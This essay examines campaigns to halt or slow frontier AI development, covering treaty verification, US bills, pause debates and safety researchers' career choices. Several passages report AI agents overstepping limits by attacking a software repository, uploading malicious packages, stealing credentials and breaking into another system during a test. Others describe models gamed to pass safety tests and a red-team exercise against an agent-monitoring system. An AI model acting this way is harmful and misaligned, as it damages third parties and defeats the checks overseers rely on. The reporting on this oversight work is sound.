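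Other people want an agreement that allows development to continue. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary by Rodriguez and Cox of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". The United States and China would each regulate their own companies and verify what the other was doing. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, and the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newest chips, because the chips would have remote kill switches or be in data centres in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

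Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the legal ones. That argument wouldn't work for a halt, because a secret project with one percent of the world's chips falls further behind only while legal projects keep advancing. Once they stop, it has time to catch up. This is why Scher and colleagues say the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Enforcing a halt would therefore require finding more of the existing chips than Plan A would.

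Krueger replies that an agreement allowing some development would fail for other reasons. The two governments would have to agree on which computations are safe, and nobody has tests that can show an AI won't go rogue. Each side could also build models specifically to pass the other's tests. One reader answered that safety standards would keep development in companies that inspectors can see, whereas a ban would leave it to secret projects. The reader also thought governments could adopt such standards in time, while support for a hard pause was far from mature. In *Treaties, Regulations, and Research can be Complements*, David Manheim largely agrees with Krueger but objects to making people choose between a ban and safety standards. Inspectors who know where the chips are could enforce either one.

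### The political record to December 2026

In March, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on AI data centres. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, it would ban companies from building or upgrading them until Congress passed an AI safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar laws.

On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. A press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the bill as forthcoming. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency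 had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison or, if they were companies, a "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

The bill defines superintelligence unusually broadly. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call that artificial general intelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a court's interpretation of the definition could decide whether companies had to delete products they already sell.

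Other members of Congress wanted much less. Common Dreams reports that, on the same day, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. In late September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On September 29, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

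The talks with China are a little closer to what campaigners want. On September 25, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. MIRI's path to a treaty includes a secure channel like this as an early step, before any limits on training. But the two governments could use the channel for years without discussing a limit. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that even Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known for his hard line on China, said a treaty might have to be "on the table".

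The public is friendlier to the campaigners than the White House is, but poll results depend on the wording. Nearly half of Americans favour a pause when asked a simple for-or-against question, but far fewer choose it when a slowdown is also an option. People who favour "a pause" may be imagining a six-month pause at American companies or a permanent treaty with inspections. A poll that described MIRI's proposal, including the ban on some research and the possible military strikes, would better measure support for it.

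Even strong public support may not change policy. One forum commenter pointed out that the public worries more about climate change and nuclear war than about AI, yet countries still produce fossil fuels and keep their nuclear weapons. Many people also oppose AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Bremmer's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026) mentions energy costs, ugly data centres and distrust of technology executives. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that job losses will cause a political reaction. Campaigners for a halt could work with these people, but such allies might settle for cheaper electricity or help for displaced workers.

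### Whether a pause would backfire

In the 2023 forum debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably make things worse, partly because alignment researchers need advanced models to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and spent much of their time on theory, some of which she considers misleading. During a pause, she expected plausible but false ideas to become orthodoxy because no experiments would refute them.

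Belrose's critics replied that MIRI's failed research doesn't discredit its view of alignment, since the problem may be as hard as MIRI says. They also doubted that methods such as RLHF, which she counted as real progress, do more than teach a model to play a nicer character. Researchers wouldn't have to return to the conditions of 2019, because MIRI's draft would let them keep today's models and the technical body could approve special training runs for safety research. Belrose's objection is stronger for faults that appear only in more capable models, because nobody could study those faults during a halt.

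She also feared that AI would advance suddenly when a pause ended. If the largest affordable training run grows fourfold each year, and a two-year pause stops training but not chip production, companies could restart with a run 16 times as large as their last. They would skip the intermediate models, in which people might have noticed new problems while the problems were still small. Krueger's plan would largely avoid this, because the chips wouldn't exist. MIRI's draft restricts research but could allow monitored factories to keep producing chips, so its limits would have to be lifted gradually.

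Belrose's third concern was that development would move elsewhere. She thought a global pause highly unlikely, so she expected campaigners to get a pause in only some countries. Her critics objected that they had never asked for a partial pause. They wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and enforcing existing law while negotiating a global agreement. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee a global agreement will follow.

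She has a point, because campaigners can choose what to ask for but not what legislators pass. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would pause American development at once and seek agreements with other countries afterwards. If those talks failed, the result would be a unilateral pause, which both sides of the debate consider inadequate. Krueger warns that such a pause "expires", and Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

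Belrose's last objection is that even a successful pause could be dangerous. She thought enforcing a global pause would very probably require something like a global government, which could become a permanent tyranny. She cited an essay on indefinite pauses by Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate. She put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if the pause worked, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only one or two percent.

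Much of the disagreement comes from these estimates. If someone considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction and sees a 35 percent chance that a halt would lead to it, a halt is worthwhile only if it reduces other risks by more than 35 percentage points. By Yudkowsky's estimates, a halt could easily do that. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a halt, but they would be wrong if Belrose's figure for tyranny were right.

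Researchers who call for a halt argue that racing ahead creates a greater risk of tyranny than a halt would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research without a world government. Krueger adds that the longer a halt is delayed, the more surveillance it would need. For now, governments mainly have to watch large data centres and a few factories. If dangerous AI could one day run on ordinary computers, they would be tempted to watch everybody. Krueger makes a persuasive case against waiting, but he doesn't show that governments would give up their new powers when the halt ended.

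### Slowing down instead

Some people who accept the danger would prefer a slowdown to a halt. One forum writer proposed spreading the progress of 2025 over five to ten years. Epoch estimates progress at about 14 points a year, so the proposal would reduce it to roughly 1.4 to 2.8. The writer argued that nobody would need to choose when to start or end the slowdown. Researchers would still get slightly better models to study, and workers, students and legislators would have time to adapt.

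A critic replied that governments would find it just as hard to choose the right speed. A stop may also be easier to enforce, because an inspector who finds a large training run knows it is illegal, whereas under a slowdown someone has to judge whether the model will be too great an improvement. The writer had also asked how anyone would know when it was safe to end a pause, and the critic answered that people who keep building AI face the same question about each new model.

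Another commenter combined the two ideas, proposing that developers stop until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most capable existing systems, then take one step forward and stop again. This would let researchers study new models, but every step would require an agreed test of understanding, and no such test exists.

Under a conditional treaty, countries would agree to stop later if the danger became clear. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* observes that many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, partly because dangerous AI may still be a long way off. Countries might accept a conditional halt more readily. Krueger objects that this plan works only if people know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and keep the ability to stop until then. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop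 dangerous abilities. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would be far more intrusive.

### What the time is for

People can campaign together for a halt while disagreeing about why they want it. Scher and colleagues want time for alignment research. They would consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and had agreed on methods for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to carry the work forward. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

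Soares and Yudkowsky would use a halt to make people smarter. When Bourgon announced MIRI's new strategy, he pointed out that officials may find it hard to tell when alignment research has succeeded, but that success in enhancing human intelligence is much clearer. Readers of his announcement were sceptical. One thought that running human minds on computers was many decades away, while dangerous AI might be only a few years off. Another feared that even a kind person with superhuman powers could destroy everyone else by accident. A third replied that copies of human minds would still probably be safer than machines trained from scratch.

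Others want the public to decide. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Sanders said people throughout the world must determine the future of humanity. On this view, solving alignment wouldn't be enough to end the halt, because a public that trusted the technology might still not want it. One supporter of MIRI's change of strategy hoped to wait until humanity had outgrown war and greed, and guessed this would take at least a century and possibly forever.

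A treaty would need to specify what the halt is for, since its members have to know what would end it. Until then, the disagreement does the campaigners little harm. It could cause trouble if alignment researchers made a breakthrough, because some members of the coalition would then want to resume development while others would think the public debate had barely begun. The disagreement also affects what a halt should forbid. Alignment researchers need powerful chips and capable models, which Krueger's plan could take away, while human enhancement and public debate can proceed without them.

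### Votes, forecasts and acceptable risk

Researchers can measure support for a halt through polls on particular treaties and the public record of votes in Congress. By the end of 2026, no American law limited how capable a model may be. Engineers could also test parts of MIRI's draft before anyone signs it, for instance by hiding a training run in a data centre and seeing whether inspectors find it. A government that wanted the option of a halt could pay for those tests without committing to one.

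The claim that governments will eventually agree is a forecast, and it would be more useful if campaigners attached a date. Claims about what a halt would do are conditional forecasts. Polls and inspections can't establish whether alignment research would thrive without new frontier models, or whether a global inspectorate would turn into a tyranny. History offers some guidance, since arms control has sometimes failed but hasn't so far produced a world government. However, no arms treaty has tried to restrict as much civilian research as a halt would.

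How much risk to accept is a value judgment. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and note that regulators demand strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. A society that tolerated such a risk from AI would therefore be treating AI very differently from nuclear power. But a seriously ill person who hopes AI will soon produce a cure might accept more risk than a healthy person would, without being wrong about any fact.

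## Researchers who share these beliefs and do not call for a halt

Many people fear AI as much as the campaigners do but have kept their jobs, moved to other employers, or left for other reasons. Comparing them with the campaigners helps show which beliefs lead someone to campaign.

Evan Hubinger still leads alignment science at Anthropic, although he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. MIRI's treaty drafters think a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a halt, so the size of Hubinger's estimate doesn't explain why he stays. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies to Jacob Coxon's resignation, beginning with Hubinger's, more shocking than the resignation itself.

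In his reply in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger only hints at his reasons, saying he believes Anthropic "is trying its best". His older posts suggest further reasons. In 2023 he thought a stop with no condition for ending it was unrealistic, and in 2025 he saw promise in having AI do the hardest alignment research. If he still holds those views, he considers a halt less achievable, and alignment research more useful, than the campaigners do. He also already runs alignment research at a leading company, whereas Coxon trained models and would have had to change jobs to work on safety.

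### Joining Anthropic while supporting a ban in principle

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk for almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar choice. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), where he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them, including Anthropic, build it yet. He supports "the right kind" of global prohibition until people understand far better how to build it safely.

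Carlsmith took the job because there is no such prohibition. He thinks a leading AI company can do some things that outsiders can't easily, such as studying the newest models, sharing evidence of danger and giving weight to calls for regulation. He believes the good Anthropic can do through such work outweighs its contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like. He adds that even if the company did more harm than good, an employee's work there could still be worthwhile.

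He has two replies to people who think everyone should work on restraining AI. One is that a pause meant to buy time for safety research needs people to do that research, and he doesn't want to stake everything on a halt long enough to manage without them. The other is that people inside a company can promote restraint, for example by publishing alarming results.

Carlsmith acknowledges two problems with his case. A document telling an AI how to behave is of little use if the AI disobeys it, and he has some sympathy with the view that most of the danger comes from disobedient AI. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly hurt its business. This second doubt weakens his case considerably, because the actions campaigners most want from a company, such as leaving the race, are expensive. He says a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race,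 and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

In terms of the earlier model, Carlsmith accepts that a good halt would greatly improve the odds, so S1 − S0 is large. He differs from the campaigners over t, the value of his own work, and perhaps over h, what he could achieve by campaigning. When a reader asked why he hadn't signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, he said he was unsure what its condition of "strong public buy-in" should mean, but that he might still sign. He could therefore support a ban publicly without leaving Anthropic.

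### From Anthropic to METR

Joe Benton, who had managed Anthropic's scalable oversight team, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he left the company in late August and would soon join METR. He thinks AI agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years and that humanity may not survive the transition. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

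In the announcement reproduced in The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits* (2026), he wants companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near misses, and meet minimum safety standards that independent bodies verify. He doesn't ask for a halt there. He hopes these measures will give companies less reason to race, and warns that a company could currently lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing".

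Two disclosures that week, made about four and eight months after the incidents, support his complaint about secrecy. According to Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, researchers revealed on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May. The agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to steal users' credentials. Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization's system during a test in January.

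Outside evaluators have also found faults inside the companies. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks in an October exercise attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators depend on the companies for access, and sometimes for permission to publish what they find.

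Better scrutiny could help both supporters and opponents of a halt. Inspectors would need methods like METR's to enforce a halt, while a company could use a favourable review to justify continuing. So a researcher can move to METR without deciding whether governments should stop development.

### Departures over other matters

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026, after Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) traces his campaign inside the company to January, when Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people. He first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use, he shifted his campaign to that issue.

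Turner gathered about 250 colleagues' signatures and wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on autonomous weapons and mass profiling. He took the idea to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis referred him to senior policy staff, who never gave him a decision. The contract says that Google's AI "should not be used" for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

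In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner attacks the argument for keeping "a seat at the table". If staff with ethical concerns couldn't win a single binding term on such a clear issue, he asks, when could they? His experience is good evidence about Google but weaker evidence about other companies, because Anthropic refused similar terms even though the government punished it for doing so. Turner also acknowledges that Google had dropped out of a $100 million contest to build software for drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

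He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. He also connects the contract to the risk of losing control of AI, since a secure military data centre may have nobody trained to read a model's reasoning for signs of deception. But he didn't leave his company to seek a halt, and he now works as an independent alignment researcher.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is much harder to interpret. Headlines quoted his statement that the "world is in peril". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* suggested that the company might be abandoning its principles to compete. Sharma had written that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, whether in himself, in society, or in the organization, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

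Sharma does not blame any particular decision in that sentence, and it applies to him as much as to his employer. According to *Anthropic's AI safety head just resigned*, he also wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company, where he had worked on flattery by AI models and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He planned to write and study poetry. His letter shows that he felt some conflict between his values and his work, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic broke a promise and no evidence that he favours a halt.

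Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic's safety staff in the same month. VKTR's *A world in peril* quotes him as warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and saying there was not much time to prevent it. He said this when announcing his new job as head of preparedness at OpenAI, a rival company. He took the job because of these concerns.

### What separates them from the campaigners

| Person | Concern shared with campaigners | Choice | What they want to improve |
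|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence | Stays at Anthropic | Alignment |
| Carlsmith | No company can build superintelligence at an acceptable risk | Joined Anthropic | Claude's intended behaviour |
| Benton | Companies are racing and neglecting safety | Left Anthropic for METR | Public knowledge and independent checks |
| Turner | Companies' promises fail under pressure | Left Google DeepMind for independent research | Contracts, audits and laws |
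| Scandinaro | Irrecoverable harm is possible, and time is short | Left Anthropic for OpenAI | Preparedness at OpenAI |
| Sharma | The world is in peril | Left Anthropic to write | Nothing specific to AI policy |

Researchers in this table fear extinction, expect powerful AI soon, consider alignment unsolved or distrust AI companies, so none of these beliefs is enough to make someone campaign for a halt. Believing in government action isn't enough either, because Turner wants laws about something other than a halt. Two other beliefs seem to matter more, namely that one's research has little chance of success and that a political campaign has a somewhat better chance. MIRI came to believe both, while Carlsmith and Benton each found another job they thought would help.

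This comparison is rough because the people differ in more than their beliefs, which makes it hard to tell whether those beliefs explain their career choices. The choices may also have shaped the beliefs. Someone who has become a campaigner has a strong reason to believe that campaigns can succeed, and someone who has joined a company has a reason to believe that insiders can influence it.

### What signatures and surveys can show

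By September 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the July letter on pacing AI development, according to Financial Express. They included several of Anthropic's founders and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The signatures show that concern is common among senior people, but not what share of alignment researchers favour a halt, because the letter did not call for one, was open to staff who don't work on alignment, and left no record of people who disagreed. The signatories would be 46 percent of eligible staff if 3,000 people could have signed, and 9 percent if 15,000 could have.

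A survey of alignment researchers would answer the question better, but the 2024 survey by AE Studio, a software company, is too old to show what they think now. It predates the attack on Hugging Face and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

A new survey should ask separately whether alignment research is on track, whether the respondent favours a slowdown, a pause or a halt, and whether they would give up research to campaign for their preferred option. It should also define each option, since a researcher might support a treaty with China but oppose an American pause. The response rate matters as much as the wording. Suppose 500 researchers receive the survey, 100 answer and 60 of those favour a halt. Newspapers would report 60 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from 12 percent if everyone who didn't answer opposes a halt to 92 percent if they all favour one.

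The same problem affects published accounts of why people left. Suppose 600 safety researchers think alignment will not be solved in time, and ten of them become campaigners and write essays giving that belief as their reason. A reader of those essays might think the belief was decisive, although the other 590 did something else. People who stay have less need to explain themselves, which is partly why essays by them, like Carlsmith's, are valuable.

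### Hindsight

The contract Google signed explains when Turner left better than it explains why he was open to leaving. In the comments on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he noted that on January 1 he had recorded a forecast about whether he would leave during 2026, so he had thought about leaving before the killings and the Pentagon's demands. He writes in the essay that he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed.

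He made the same objection before he left Google. While he still worked there, Fortune (2026) quoted a public post in which he said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and complained that Google couldn't veto how the government used its AI.

Benton left before Coxon resigned but published his reasons three days after the resignation. He says he had already planned to write about his decision, and that Coxon's announcement made him want to say more now. His reasons may be the same ones he had in August, but he chose which to emphasize during a week of public argument about extinction.

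Outsiders can also attribute a departure to a motive the person never gave. Jeff Dean left Google in August to found a company, and said his team wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Leaving was consistent with his 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, whatever his motive, and Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured it. Turner conceded, however, that no public information linked the departure to the contract.

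### Money, standing and personal fit

Researchers who stay at AI companies have a financial interest in doing so. A reader of Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. METR's job listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gives a range of $250,000 to $450,000. If both figures are right, moving from Anthropic to METR could cut a researcher's pay by $100,000 to $300,000 a year, though METR's pay is still high.

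Equity creates a more direct conflict, because a safety decision that hurts the company also lowers the value of its employees' shares. One reader told Carlsmith that someone who helps evaluate Claude shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the answer is that Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real, but decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted money to give away, to help his family, and for security and freedom. He promised to keep reconsidering and to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

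Another Anthropic employee replied that equity accounted for only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure on their judgment. They thought colleagues, a prestigious job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge mattered more. Someone answered that people can't always notice what influences them, and the employee accepted this. If the employee's estimate is right, refusing shares would remove a visible conflict of interest but leave the stronger influences in place.

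People who leave have interests too. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within a day or so, according to Axios, and readers of Turner's essay called him a rare person of principle. Campaigners may come to depend on such approval, and on donors who share their fear. An organization that exists to stop superintelligence would find it awkward to say that alignment was going well.

Leaving can also be expensive. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares and said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. This is good evidence that his warning was sincere and not marketing for Anthropic, though his forecast could still be mistaken.

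Personal fit may explain as much as any of these interests. Benton's experience supervising AI is useful for evaluation work, and Carlsmith thinks his background suits the questions that Claude's designers face. Either might have been only an average campaigner. A researcher who hates public argument could agree fully with MIRI's case and still do more good in a laboratory. Researchers might not mention poor fit in an essay, because saying they would be bad at campaigning sounds less serious than disagreeing about strategy.

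### Ways to test the motives

The simplest test is to compare what people wrote before and after a move. This is possible for Carlsmith because he published his views, along with some conditions for leaving, before he started work. For example, he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing publicly as much as he wants. If that happened and he stayed, his reasons for staying would deserve more suspicion.

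Researchers could do the same for a larger group. Suppose people who join AI companies lower their average estimate of the risk from 20 to 12 percent over two years, while similar people who stay outside lower theirs from 20 to 17. Joining would then account for about five of the eight points, if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Those five points might reflect bias or what employees learn from unreleased models. Comparing employees who hold shares with those who don't would help separate the two.

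Another test is whether resignations over safety cluster just after shares vest, as we would expect if money keeps worried people in their jobs. Coxon left just before his vested, but that is only one case. Companies have the dates and could let an outside researcher study them without naming anyone. Researchers could also survey staff anonymously about whether they favour a halt and compare the answers with what staff say in public. A large gap would suggest that people were protecting their jobs or their standing.

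### Why a suspect motive does not refute an argument

Even if one of these tests showed that someone stayed for the money, their argument could still be right. Carlsmith's claim that a pause needs safety researchers would be equally strong or weak if he had refused his shares. Similarly, whether a campaigner enjoys the attention has no bearing on whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, which depends on electricity, chips and the inspectors themselves.

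Motives matter more when readers have to take someone's word. Outsiders can't verify Coxon's description of the mood at Anthropic, or Carlsmith's impression that the company does more good than harm, so readers can reasonably ask what each of them stood to gain. Testimony against the speaker's own interest, such as Hubinger's about his employer, deserves extra weight for the same reason.
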